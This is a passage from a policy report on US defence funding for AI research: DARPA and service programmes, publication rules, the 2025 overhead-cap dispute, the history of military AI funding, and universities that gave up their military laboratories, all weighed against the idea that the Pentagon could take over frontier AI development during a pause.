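One example Widder and colleagues describe is ECOLE ("Environment-driven conceptual learning"), a call that DARPA's Information Innovation Office published in September 2022. The call concerned intelligence analysts who have to review large amounts of images, video and documents quickly. DARPA wanted software that could learn a new concept by working with an analyst and then store it in symbolic form, as explicit statements about what things are and how they relate. An ordinary neural network instead stores what it has learned across millions of numbers that nobody can read. Applicants also had to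 propose a framework that could grow into a global web of knowledge.

Teams respond to a DARPA call for proposals with a technical plan and a price. Government reviewers judge the scientific merit of each proposal, its relevance to DARPA's mission and whether the cost is realistic. The agency commonly funds several teams with competing approaches, and often pays a separate group to test what they produce. A university may lead a team or work for a company that does.

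The work then proceeds in phases, each with milestones. In a programme like ECOLE, a milestone might require the software to recognise a new type of vehicle nine times out of ten after an analyst has shown it five examples. The testers run each team's software on the same tasks, and the manager uses the results to decide which teams continue. The first contract usually commits DARPA only to the first phase and leaves the rest as options, so the agency can drop a team or end the programme by declining to pay for the next phase.

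If the work succeeds, DARPA looks for another organisation, usually one of the armed services or a company, to take it over rather than maintaining the result itself. By then the programme manager has often left, and the successor has other ideas.

DARPA can therefore return to the same problem years later with a new programme. In March 2010, it issued a call for Mind's Eye, a programme to build a "smart camera" for uncrewed ground vehicles. The camera was supposed to recognise actions such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint, detect anything unusual, predict what would happen next and send its operator a text message about it. Twelve years later, ECOLE again combined machine learning with explicit reasoning to interpret video, this time with a human analyst closely involved. Widder and colleagues suggest that DARPA may have brought the analyst back because it recognised the limits of the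 2010 plan.

Starting again like this is a reasonable way to explore a hard problem, since the agency can abandon bad ideas without losing much. But it is poorly suited to frontier development, where much of a company's progress comes from keeping its data, its software and most of its engineers from one large model to the next.

Defence funding for university AI research is modest by the standards of AI companies. If DARPA's 2026 budget were shared equally among its roughly 100 programme managers, each would have about $48 million to split among all their teams. Most of those managers work on something other than AI.

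### Smaller and longer grants

The research offices of the Army, Navy and Air Force work at a slower pace. They keep calls for proposals open for long periods, and scientists can approach a programme officer with their own topics. Grants often run for three years, and the officer judges them largely by the papers published and the students trained. The Navy's $750,000 early-career award might support a couple of doctoral students and part of a professor's summer salary.

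The Pentagon makes larger awards to groups through the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI). It announces a list of topics each year and funds teams that usually span several universities and disciplines, typically for three years with an option for two more. The Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship funds individual professors to do what its 2024 call describes as "blue sky" research. According to Widder and colleagues, under the same call, the research should also be relevant to long-term national security and the programme should train students "for the defense workforce".

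The 2027 budget request would cut some of this money. The Army's line for University Research Initiatives, which supports MURI awards among other things, would fall from $105 million in 2026 to $63 million. Its line for university and industry research centres would fall from $72 million to $54 million.

*Spurring Science* (Schoeberl and Dohmen, 2023), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the best count of who received AI grants, though it is now a few years old. It covers 235,692 competitive federal grants that began between January 2017 and May 2023. A commercial database classified 19,459 of them under the field of AI and image processing.

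The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, awarded about 8,800 of the AI grants, or 45%. The Navy came second with about 2,300, or 12%. But AI made up a larger share of grants at the armed services than at most civilian agencies. It accounted for 28% of the Navy's grants and about a quarter of the Army's and the Air Force's, compared with 13% of the National Science Foundation's. At DARPA the share was over 30%.

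These are counts, so they do not show what share of federal money for academic computer science comes from defence. One MURI award can be worth ten small grants, and the study leaves out contracts, which DARPA uses heavily. Universities also vary widely in how much they depend on defence funding. Carnegie Mellon, a leading university in AI, gets 42% of its research funding from the Pentagon, according to 2023 figures that Widder and colleagues cite.

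The federal government as a whole awarded about 3,200 AI grants a year throughout the period, or 8% to 9% of all its grants. That number stayed steady while AI companies went from publishing research to selling products used by millions of people.

Defence agencies were more likely than civilian ones to give AI grants to companies, but the recipients were rarely companies that train frontier models. Schoeberl and Dohmen found that 78% of the companies receiving federal AI grants had 100 employees or fewer, counting only companies whose size they could establish.

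### Why most campus work is public

Defence-funded university research is mostly open because of a Cold War rule. National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan signed in 1985, defines *fundamental research* as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely. Under the directive, agencies are supposed to leave such research unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires secrecy, they are supposed to classify the work, and to make that decision before awarding the funding.

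A 2010 Pentagon memorandum tied the rule to the budget categories. Work funded under 6.1 normally counts as fundamental research wherever it takes place. Applied research funded under 6.2 normally counts if a university does it on campus, unless it is likely to reveal how a military system performs. Projects under 6.3 get no such presumption, so a contract may well require the Pentagon's approval before anyone publishes.

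Universities have their own reasons to insist on openness. Doctoral students need publications to get jobs, and many are foreign citizens who could not work on a restricted project. According to Widder and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon by default requires defence funding to come without limits on publication. Its academic departments can do restricted work only by exception, but the university accepts such work in separate, "semi-autonomous" units.

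The rule matters because the displacement argument predicts a secret programme. Defence-funded research by campus groups is mostly available to everyone, including the rivals whom the Pentagon fears. To make frontier research secret, the Pentagon would have to classify it, and would then lose most of the people who now do university research. The restricted units would be a better starting point because they already have the legal arrangements for secret work, but they are a small part of the system.

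### The fight over overhead

In 2025 the Pentagon tried to make university research cheaper. A research grant covers direct costs, such as salaries and equipment, plus a percentage for *indirect costs*, such as laboratory buildings, electricity and administration. Each university negotiates its percentage with the government. For a project with direct costs of $1 million, a university with a negotiated rate of 50% gets another $500,000. At 15% it gets $150,000 and has to find the remaining $350,000 elsewhere or do without.

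Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a 15% cap on indirect cost rates in May 2025, and Under Secretary Emil Michael followed with a second memorandum in June, according to the National Law Review's *When Agencies Play Ostrich*. The cap was to apply to new awards and, through renegotiation or termination, to existing ones. University associations sued within days. They warned that the policy would undermine defence-funded work in fields such as AI and quantum computing, according to ACE's *Higher Education Associations Fight Federal Cuts to Indirect Cost Rates* (2026).

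A federal judge suspended the cap almost at once. In July, Murphy (2025) wrote in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Relief* that this was the government's fourth attempt at a policy that courts had consistently found unlawful. He struck the cap down on 10 October and criticised the department's "obtuseness to the obvious effects of this policy, including on their own mission" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Research Universities Defeat DoD Cap on Research Cost Rates*, 2025). The department dropped its appeal in early 2026. In August the judge ordered it to pay $450,447 of the universities' legal fees, and it is appealing that order (Setty, 2026, *DOD Seeks 1st Circ. Relief Over Fee Award In Grant Cap Case*).

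In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed new rules for grants across the federal government, and they are still pending. The rules would widen the government's power to suspend and cancel grants and would restrict international collaboration, according to the Daily Bruin's *How the Trump administration’s revamp of funding guidelines could threaten research* (2026). They would also limit the use of grant money for conferences and publication, according to KNKX's *Officials push back on federal changes that could impact WA science news* (2026). This would make it harder to share results even where the fundamental-research rule allows it. A Senate spending bill contained a clause to delay the new rules until 11 December 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan scientists concerned about proposed rule to politically control research funding* (2026), though KNKX notes that both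 chambers had to approve the delay.

The dispute is some evidence of what Pentagon leaders want. About seven months after trying to cap overhead, the same officials issued a strategy for military AI dominance. They may have seen the cap only as a way to cut waste, but if they had expected to need universities for a frontier AI programme, they would have had a good reason to leave this funding alone.

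### What the Pentagon asks researchers for

Widder and colleagues read defence agencies' calls for proposals to find out what the agencies want from academic AI research. They started with 46,175 funding calls from grants.gov, the US government's public database. Of these, 9,292 came from the Pentagon. The researchers kept only the documents in PDF format, which left 7,187 from late 2007 to late 2023.

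There was too much material to read closely, so the researchers used software to search and sort it. They searched for keywords and grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters, which identified programmes that the Pentagon repeats every year. They also used a topic model to sort passages into 40 themes, based on which words tend to appear together. They then chose documents to interpret in detail, including three long-running series (MURI, the Vannevar Bush fellowships and the Minerva programme for social science) and a set of DARPA calls that mention AI.

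They concluded that the funding calls work as "mutual enlistment". Agencies draw academics into military problems by rewarding proposals that serve defence needs, and academics draw agencies towards currently fashionable methods. The Vannevar Bush calls on neuroscience show both effects. In 2016 they dealt largely with helping soldiers cope with sleep loss and too much information, and with recovery from brain injuries. In later years most of the content concerned the brain as a source of ideas for AI, and interfaces connecting soldiers to AI systems.

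Widder and colleagues also found a pattern they call "one small problem". A funding call praises a method for its successes, points out that it fails under realistic conditions and offers money to fix this. A 2021 MURI call, for example, praised reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for its results in chess and Go, but expressed doubt that it would work on practical problems.

In 2017 and 2018, several of the funding calls in the study treated deep learning, the method behind today's frontier models, as unsuitable for military use. One referred to its "crippling fragility", and some barred applicants from using it. Attitudes had changed by about 2020, after the method had succeeded elsewhere. A 2024 call focused on generative adversarial networks, a technique that academics had introduced ten years earlier.

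An agency can reasonably avoid the dominant method because industry already pays for it and somebody should fund the alternatives. But on this evidence, the Pentagon's basic research programmes were following the field by the late 2010s. If universities and companies stopped producing new methods, the people who write these funding calls would lose their main source of ideas. "Mutual enlistment" is usually a criticism of academics who take military money, but it also implies that the military depends on continued civilian progress.

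A solicitation describes what an agency hopes to buy, but not who won the money, what they did with it or whether anything worked. Widder and colleagues say that a study of the actual awards would deepen their analysis. They picked their examples to illustrate an argument, so the study cannot show how common each pattern is. Grants.gov also leaves out classified research and much of what the Pentagon buys through ordinary contracts.

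### Is it military research at all?

Many scientists who accept defence money would deny that it makes them part of a military effort, because they see most of this work as general science that happens to have a military sponsor. The department's definition of basic research excludes specific applications. The results appear in ordinary journals, and a hospital can use a better method for recognising objects as easily as an air force can. A sentence about the battlefield in a call for proposals may do little more than justify the funding, as a sentence about curing cancer does in an application to study yeast. The scientist might have done the same research for a civilian agency.

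Widder and colleagues reply that the label "basic" lets researchers avoid thinking about where their work leads. Some of their examples are hard to describe as general science. In one call, nominally for basic research, the Army asked for work on an "Internet of Battlefield Things", and in another it suggested that the laser-sensing research could help artillery find targets. Other examples support the scientists. A 2019 MURI call highlighted how efficiently octopuses learn, a subject with no obvious military content.

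The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Whether a professor shares responsibility for a weapon is a moral question, and general science could still contribute to one. A pause raises the separate question of whether the research would stop. The more a project resembles general science, the harder it would be to fit under an exemption for *exclusively* military work, like the one in the EU's AI Act. Projects such as the battlefield network would probably continue under such an exemption, but they mostly apply AI to particular military tasks and would do little to advance general-purpose models.

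### People, ideas and prototypes

The funding system is good at training researchers, some of whom later work for the Pentagon or its contractors. It is also good at keeping alternatives to popular methods alive and producing prototypes that show whether an idea can work. Programme managers also get to know many experts they can call on. Schoeberl and Dohmen found that 61% of AI grant recipients had received more than one such grant. They attribute this partly to working relationships between scientists and agencies.

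Training a frontier model requires almost the opposite arrangement, with one team, one very large computer and a plan lasting years. If a young professor spent the navy's entire $750,000 on computing, at $2 an hour for each AI chip, the money would keep about 14 chips running for three years. The training run in the earlier example used 10,000 chips for 100 days. Pooling grants would not help much, because each pays for a different project at a different university, and most of the money goes on people.

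DARPA has far more to spend, and its director could in principle put a large part of the budget into a single model. The agency would then have to cancel many programmes in other fields, employ engineers for longer than it usually keeps anyone and operate the model once it was built. The Pentagon would effectively be creating a new organisation and using DARPA's budget to start it.

Defence officials may look beyond universities when they want their own AI infrastructure. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $4.2 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", which received no money in either of the two previous years, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*. The sum is in the procurement budget and is almost twice the request for basic research in all the sciences.

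## What defence-funded AI research has delivered since the 1960s

Defence agencies paid for most American AI research in the field's first few decades, leaving a long record of what the money produced and how they responded when results came late. A military that took over frontier development would have to fund it through years with few results, so the past patience of military funders matters to the displacement argument.

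### Grants on a handshake

AI began with civilian money. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field, and two of the workshop's four organisers worked for Bell Laboratories and IBM, according to the National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999). IBM soon lost interest, and in about 1960 an internal report argued strongly against broad support for AI. By then the Air Force and the Navy were paying for much of the academic work. Military agencies were the obvious sponsors because they supplied about 80% of all federal research and development money in the 1950s, according to *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM.

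Defence funding for computing research grew after 1962, when ARPA (now DARPA) opened an office for it. The office's first director, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, wanted interactive computers and told the Pentagon that AI was a key to better command-and-control systems. The office's budget rose from $9 million in 1962 to $23 million in 1970, according to the National Research Council's *The Organization of Federal Support* (1999). The National Academies report that within two years of opening, the office was giving more to computer science than all other federal agencies combined.

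Much of the AI money went to MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon. ARPA held no formal competition for it and asked for no specific product. A programme manager with a good idea had to convince only the head of the office and the head of the agency. The largest grant, for MIT's Project MAC, was $25 million between 1963 and 1970 and mainly paid for a computer that many people could use at once. The AI share of that grant is uncertain. One National Research Council account puts it at roughly a third of an annual budget of $2.3 million, while another mentions $1 million for MIT's AI laboratory.

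These grants helped build a scientific field. The programming language LISP, which John McCarthy began at MIT with military support, introduced ways of managing a computer's memory that later languages such as Java adopted. A research institute at Stanford built Shakey, a wheeled robot that planned its own movements. The number of American university departments in computer science and engineering rose from 6 in 1965 to 56 in 1975, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999).

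Progress towards general intelligence fell far short of what the researchers had predicted. In 1960, Herbert Simon of Carnegie Tech forecast that in much less than 25 years machines would be able to do any job in an organisation.

### Congress asks for military relevance

In November 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress barred the Pentagon from funding research without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The ban, section 203 of *Public Law 91-121*, is usually called the Mansfield Amendment after the senator who sponsored it. It covered only research funds for fiscal year 1970, according to GAO's *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, and Congress loosened the wording a year later.

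The amendment had less direct effect than its reputation suggests. The Air Force told Physics Today in 1970 that the projects it might have to question under section 203 were worth far less than the budget cut it already faced. It used the section mainly to decide which programmes to cut.

ARPA's computing office originally classed all its work as basic research, but by the early 1970s more than half of its budget was for applied research. George Heilmeier, who became the agency's director in 1975, pressed the office to make AI produce something useful. The same year, Pentagon funding for mathematics and computer science fell to its lowest level in two decades.

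The civilian National Science Foundation took over some of the basic research from the Pentagon. Its computing office raised spending on such work from $4.1 million in 1971 to $9 million in 1973, but according to the National Research Council, this only partly made up for the Pentagon's cuts.

Accounts differ on how badly the cuts hurt AI. Communications of the ACM points out that the AI interest group of the main American computing society grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. It argues that the cuts hurt a few elite laboratories, whose members later wrote the field's memoirs. But membership measures interest rather than funding, so the field could have grown while its most expensive projects shrank.

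### Speech Understanding Research, 1971–76

Lawrence Roberts, who then ran ARPA's computing office, wanted a computer that could understand 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. A National Academy of Sciences committee advised against the project. His own advisers proposed a target of 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a few people on a restricted subject. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund a second five-year project afterwards.

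Of the systems the contractors demonstrated in 1976, Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to the target and may have exceeded it. But DARPA had not settled in advance how to test the systems, and some of its managers concluded that the programme had failed. The agency cancelled the second project. According to the National Research Council, Licklider later said that the work had met its main objectives but had not produced a conspicuously good device.

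The programme had also supported an approach that most AI researchers at the time thought eccentric. James and Janet Baker, two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, built their program on probabilities, including how often one word follows another, instead of rules of grammar. If a sound could be either "two" or "too", the program chose whichever was more likely given the neighbouring words.

The Bakers joined IBM in 1975, where a group under Frederick Jelinek developed similar statistical methods while DARPA was out of the field. Their program there took about an hour to decode one sentence. DARPA returned to large-scale speech research in 1984 and gave the Bakers' own company, Dragon Systems, a contract in 1986. In 1997 Dragon released a dictation program for continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

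Today's language models also learn by predicting the next word or part of a word, though they use huge neural networks instead of tables of word counts. DARPA therefore helped fund an early form of language modelling, then stopped funding it for eight years while a company continued the work.

### Strategic Computing, 1983–93

DARPA launched its most ambitious AI programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative, in response to Japan's "Fifth Generation" computer project, arguing that national security required a strong American computer industry. The initiative was supposed to make AI programs a thousand times faster, improve machine vision and speech understanding, and create an AI industry.

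The National Research Council gives the planned cost as $1 billion over ten years in one chapter and $600 million in another, probably because the smaller figure covered only the first five years. DARPA spent over $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, according to War on the Rocks. Between nearly half and 60% of the money, depending on the account, went to industry, and most of the main contractors for software and AI were established defence firms.

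*Strategic Computing* (Roland, 2002) reproduces DARPA's diagram of its plan, a pyramid with chips and other infrastructure at the bottom, general AI techniques above them, and military applications near the top. DARPA manager Clint Kelly helped choose three applications that seemed within reach of the technology and likely to interest the armed services, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*.

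- The Autonomous Land Vehicle was supposed to cross hostile terrain for the Army, using cameras and other sensors. By 1987 it could follow a road on a test site at about 20 kilometres an hour, though shadows confused it. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) still regards it as a major advance in outdoor robotics.
- The Pilot's Associate was supposed to respond to a fighter pilot's spoken commands. It worked in simulators but never entered service with a squadron.
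- The Navy's battle-management project used *expert systems*, programs that apply rules written down from interviews with specialists. The Pacific Fleet tried one that suggested which ship could replace another that had become unavailable. This was the closest of the three to ordinary military use.

Federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and defence agencies supplied about 84% of it in both years. Private investment followed, especially in firms that made expensive computers designed to run LISP. That market collapsed when cheaper general-purpose workstations caught up. Expert systems were hard to maintain because a small change in working practice could make their rules obsolete. Contractors also struggled to meet the initiative's milestones. From 1987 Jacob Schwartz, the new head of DARPA's computing office, cut the AI budget, and the initiative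 increasingly concentrated on fast computers for tasks such as weather modelling.

DARPA's work in this period produced a useful planning tool called DART, which helped schedule the movement of troops and supplies for the Gulf War of 1990–91. A former director reportedly said that DART had justified the agency's entire investment in AI. The National Research Council takes this from a paraphrase in a report by an association of AI researchers, so the claim is second-hand and comes from an interested party. Still, DART shows that armed forces can benefit from AI research that produces nothing close to general intelligence.

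In 1989 Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon described a small neural network that learned to steer a van from pictures of the road, each paired with the correct steering direction. DARPA's Strategic Computing initiative helped fund the work, though it was a minor part of a programme built largely on hand-written rules. It looks more important now because this kind of learning later prevailed over hand-written rules.

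### How far the money swings

The Reagan administration's defence build-up gave military agencies more control over computer science research. In a 1986 article, the Berkeley computer scientist Clark Thompson calculated that the National Science Foundation's share of funding for basic academic research in the field fell from 69% in 1976 to about 31% in 1985. When he included applied research, military agencies directed more than half of the total.

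Thompson was arguing that military influence had become excessive, and he had to guess the contribution from industry and the states. Other figures are consistent with his estimate. Thurston (1987), in *Military funding in mathematics*, cites the foundation's director as saying that the military share of all federal research and development money rose from about 50% in 1980 to 72% in 1985. That share includes the development of weapons such as missiles, so it is a poor measure of support for AI. The foundation's share fell because defence spending grew even faster than its own computing budget, which quadrupled between 1973 and 1985.

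Defence money for universities shrank in the early 2000s while DARPA's total budget grew. IEEE Spectrum reported that, by DARPA's own count, its computer science awards to universities fell 41%, from $207 million in 2002 to $123 million in 2004. Including classified work and projects on which a university was a subcontractor, the fall was only 25%, from $215 million to $161 million. The difference between the two counts grew from $8 million to $38 million, so more of the remaining work was classified or directed by another organisation.

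DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, denied that the agency had turned to short-term projects. He told Congress that DARPA now funded much of its computer science within programmes that combined several disciplines. Others familiar with Pentagon budgets told the magazine that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had created pressure to produce things generals could use immediately.

David Patterson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wanted to use machine learning to make large computer systems more reliable. DARPA took many months to reject his proposal, and the National Science Foundation also rejected it. Google, Microsoft and Sun Microsystems then agreed to pay for a laboratory, each giving $500,000 a year for five years. The $7.5 million total was small for any of them, and the Berkeley group could still publish its results.

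### Two races in the desert

DARPA's Grand Challenges of 2004 and 2005 used a prize instead of a research contract. Congress had set a goal for a third of the Army's ground combat vehicles to operate without crews by 2015. DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle finished fastest on a course of about 140 miles through the Mojave Desert.

Nobody won DARPA's first Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles held in March 2004. The best vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon, got just over seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize and repeated the contest 19 months later. Five vehicles completed the new 132-mile course, and Stanford's entry, Stanley, won in just under seven hours. Part of Stanley's software learned during the race. It used lasers to identify safe ground close to the vehicle, then searched the camera image for similar-looking ground further ahead.

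DARPA also paid to organise the events, but the teams found sponsors and covered many of their own costs. The agency held the final race of the series in a mock town in 2007. In 2009 Google hired several leading participants to start the self-driving car project that became Waymo. The Army missed the 2015 goal. The contests gave a civilian industry its early staff and confidence, but the military got much less than it had hoped for.

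### AI Next, 2018

DARPA announced in 2018 that it would invest more than $2 billion in a campaign called AI Next. DARPA's deputy director, Peter Highnam (2018), described the history of AI as three waves. The first used hand-written knowledge and the second used machine learning. DARPA wanted to create the third, in which systems would understand context and be able to explain their conclusions.

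The money went to many projects on subjects such as common-sense reasoning, protection against deliberate deception, and learning from less data. DARPA promised to take small exploratory studies from proposal to contract in under three months. The campaign produced research papers, tests and software, but no general-purpose model comparable to those of the AI companies. DARPA gradually replaced it with newer programmes and announced a successor, AI Forward, in 2023.

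Four months before Highnam's presentation, OpenAI had published its first GPT model, trained on eight graphics chips for a month. AI Next could have paid for thousands of such experiments. Companies then achieved much of the common-sense reasoning that DARPA wanted by enlarging second-wave systems and training them on more data.

DARPA was trying to reduce the amount of data that AI needed just as greater scale was about to produce better results. Its choice was still reasonable at the time, because armed forces often have few examples of what they need to recognise, such as a new enemy vehicle, and few researchers in 2018 foresaw how much models would improve as they grew.

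### Who paid for today's methods

Frontier language models build on a few advances in neural networks. *Backpropagation* calculates how much each connection in a network contributed to an error, so that a program can correct all of them together. A *convolutional network* looks for the same small patterns in every part of an image. ImageNet is a collection of millions of labelled photographs. AlexNet, a convolutional network, won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a margin that persuaded much of the field to adopt neural networks. The *transformer*, the network design OpenAI used for the GPT models, lets each word in a passage draw directly on the others.

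The table traces the money mainly through the acknowledgements in the original papers and the researchers' employers.

| Advance | Where | Who paid | Defence money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, in the form that became popular (1986) | University of California, San Diego, and Carnegie Mellon | System Development Foundation and Office of Naval Research | Yes |
| Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation (1989) | Bell Laboratories | AT&T | None known |
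| ImageNet (2009) | Princeton | National Science Foundation, technology companies and university fellowships | None known for the collection itself |
| AlexNet (2012) | University of Toronto | Mainly Canadian public research funds | None known |
| Transformer (2017) | Google | Google | None known |
| First GPT models (2018–19) | OpenAI | Private donors and investors | None known |

Only the oldest of the six, backpropagation, has clear defence funding. Even that idea did not come solely from defence-funded work, since Seppo Linnainmaa had published the underlying mathematics in Finland in 1970. Geoffrey Hinton, who worked on both backpropagation and AlexNet, moved from Carnegie Mellon to Toronto in 1987, partly because he was reluctant to take Pentagon money.

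Defence funding looks more important when we count the earlier work and money that later AI research relied on. The Navy paid for the lab where Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network, in the 1950s. It also helped to fund WordNet, the dictionary-like database that gave ImageNet its categories. The System Development Foundation got its money from the sale of a company that began by writing software for the Air Force. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, measured translation quality with BLEU, a scoring method that IBM researchers developed in 2002 with some DARPA support.

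DARPA also contributed to the hardware. Funding for its programme for designing complex chips grew from less than $15 million in 1979 to over $93 million in 1982, according to the National Research Council. The programme supported a layout program at Berkeley that became the basis for several commercial chip-design tools, and a service that let universities manufacture small batches of experimental chips. This work helped to build an industry that later benefited companies training language models, though that was not its purpose.

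### Early patron or absent one

The National Research Council credits funding from defence agencies with making AI possible. IBM and AT&T reduced their early AI programmes when it became clear that fundamental research might take more than a decade to produce anything they could sell. Federal agencies, above all DARPA, kept funding the research and trained the people who later taught the subject and founded companies.

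The early record is good evidence that a military can support AI when no commercial market exists. A civilian pause would create a similar situation, so the early record supports the displacement argument better than the later one does. The terms of the early grants fit the argument less well. ARPA let researchers choose their own problems and publish the results, and demanded little of military value. Communications of the ACM calls the founders of AI "brilliant boondogglers" who spent Cold War money on their own obsessions. A secret frontier programme would not be open in this way, and its sponsors would probably demand much more of military value.

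It would also cost far more. The whole budget of ARPA's computing office in 1970 was a little under $200 million in today's money, less than one-twentieth of what the Pentagon has requested for its own AI infrastructure in 2027.

Critics of the agencies can point to how often they withdrew funding. Federal funding for machine translation largely ended after a critical report in 1966, DARPA stopped funding speech research ten years later, and AI funding under Strategic Computing was cut about halfway through the programme. On this reading, the agencies lacked the patience for the approach that eventually succeeded.

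Defence agencies funded neural networks repeatedly, from Rosenblatt's perceptron to Pomerleau's van. In 2009, three years before AlexNet, DARPA opened a programme called Deep Learning, which supported work at Stanford. But the agencies did not pick one of these successes and spend heavily on making it larger. Google and OpenAI did, and Google could use the results in products that already had hundreds of millions of users.

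If civilian developers paused, a gap like DARPA's eight years without funding speech recognition would matter less than it would in a race, though a military programme would probably lose much of its staff during the gap. Fear of a rival has also revived funding before. The Soviet launch of Sputnik led to the creation of ARPA, and Japan's computer project helped to justify Strategic Computing. The Pentagon might be more patient than it was with speech recognition in 1976 if a pause left it worried about China.

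### Secret work and modern scale

Public histories may miss important work at secretive institutions because the results were never published. Speech researchers adopted a statistical method called the hidden Markov model, which the National Research Council traces partly to two mathematicians at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. The two published their mathematics in 1967. If they had kept it secret, historians of speech recognition could not have credited them.

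The National Research Council based its history of AI largely on published accounts and interviews with the heads of research centres, and it did not study national-security benefits. Its evidence is therefore much stronger on what defence money did for computer science than on what the armed forces got in return.

None of the programmes from Project MAC to AI Next tried to train a single very large model. Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP on two graphics cards made for computer games, so a military laboratory could have done it in secret in an ordinary office. OpenAI reported using about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020, about 600,000 times as much. Past AI grants are therefore weak evidence of whether a defence agency could manage work on that scale.

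The closest precedent, though not an AI project, is SAGE, an air-defence system that used a network of computers to track aircraft by radar. The Air Force had MIT and several companies build it in the 1950s. IBM made 56 computers for it and had 7,000 to 8,000 employees on the project at the peak. The system cost an estimated $8 billion to $12 billion, according to the National Research Council, or roughly $90 billion to $130 billion in today's money. SAGE worked, and it advanced civilian computing considerably. But by the time the last of its 23 centres opened in 1963, the main Soviet threat had shifted from bombers, which it could track, to missiles.

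## Earlier cases in which scientists or companies refused military work

Defence agencies have often lost interest in AI researchers, but sometimes researchers or their employers have turned the agencies down. Each refusal is a rough natural experiment, since it changes one condition while much else stays the same. If the military still got what it wanted on time, that is evidence that restraint is futile, while a long delay or a worse result is evidence that it isn't. The evidence is limited because nobody can observe what would have happened without the refusal.

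### Two universities give up their laboratories

MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory designed guidance systems, which steer a missile or spacecraft using instruments on board. Its designs included the systems for the Apollo Moon missions and for Polaris and Poseidon, the nuclear missiles carried by the Navy's submarines. In 1969 the laboratory received about $27 million a year from the Pentagon, half its budget, according to The Harvard Crimson (1969).

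That spring, students and staff opposed to the Vietnam War demanded an end to weapons work at MIT. They objected especially to Poseidon's multiple warheads, which they expected to speed up the arms race. In October MIT's governing body decided to take no new weapons development contracts, and MIT's president, Howard Johnson, announced that the university would not renew the Polaris and Poseidon guidance contract, as The Harvard Crimson reported. After a trial year, Johnson concluded that MIT would have to part with the laboratory because it could not comply with the new policy.

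According to the laboratory's anniversary history, *Draper at 25* (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998), MIT then renamed the laboratory after its founder, Charles Stark Draper, made it a separate division in 1970 and released it as an independent non-profit company in July 1973. The Pentagon's research director, John Foster, helped arrange the separation, and all the government contracts passed to the new company.

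In 1971, while the laboratory still belonged to MIT, the Navy put it in charge of guidance for its next missile, Trident I. A campus committee had delayed the laboratory's proposal for the project because it doubted that the work fitted the new policy, but the company's souvenir history mentions no lasting damage. A company is likely to play down trouble in a souvenir history, but the missile first flew in January 1977 and entered service in October 1979, and these dates make a serious disruption unlikely. Draper, as the company now calls itself, points out that Trident I had twice the range of Poseidon. Range depends mostly on the rocket, so this is poor evidence about the quality of the guidance work.

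Many of the protesters had hoped that MIT would keep the laboratory and turn it towards peaceful work, but MIT gave up the power to do that when it let the laboratory go. The Pentagon still had a supplier, which could now make decisions without asking a university and, by its own account, cost the government less. MIT also kept ties to the laboratory. In 1979 a third of the company's directors had MIT affiliations, and more than 300 MIT students worked, studied or did research there, according to a later article in The Harvard Crimson.

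Stanford University went through much the same dispute over the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which built the robot Shakey. *The Cold War and American Science* (Leslie, 1993) reports that SRI held $28.7 million in military contracts in 1969, while the university itself held $16.4 million. SRI's work included studies of chemical weapons and of counterinsurgency in Thailand. A committee of staff and students recommended selling SRI with a binding condition against such "morally offensive" research. In May 1969 the trustees decided to sell it without conditions, because they thought restrictions would cripple a good institute.

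Stanford also banned most secret research on its campus, where one group of laboratories held about $2 million in classified contracts. Within months, a good part of the secret work had moved to SRI, a couple of miles away. By the autumn, 25 employees of a laboratory that had closed had gone there, taking $800,000 in contracts with them. Six of their colleagues started businesses.

SRI continued to do classified work, including radar studies. Its revenue rose from about $65 million in 1968 to $163 million in 1981, and Woodward, in *SRI International, Inc*, concludes that the break with Stanford did no lasting harm. But American prices rose about 2.6-fold over those years, so revenue did not quite keep up with inflation. INFORMS's *A History of Stanford Research Institute* describes an institute that kept growing but struggled to find steady income. Defence remained its main government customer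 for decades. Washington Technology's *2014 Top 100* lists $223 million in revenue for SRI, $143 million of it from defence.

In both cases, the people who refused the work were not the ones doing it. Draper called MIT's review an "inquisition", and a poll of SRI's employees found little support for any restrictions. The engineers wanted to continue, their sponsor wanted to keep paying them, and the universities could only decide whether the work continued under their names.

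The longer-term effects may have been worse for the Pentagon. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) studies the fall in defence funding for universities after 1970, which reached nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s. It compares young scientists who had defence money in 1970 with similar colleagues who did not. The funded scientists were more likely to leave universities, and many went into industry. In the technologies most exposed to the cuts, defence patents that drew on science increased at first and then went into a long decline. Fewer people with doctorates entered the defence industry.

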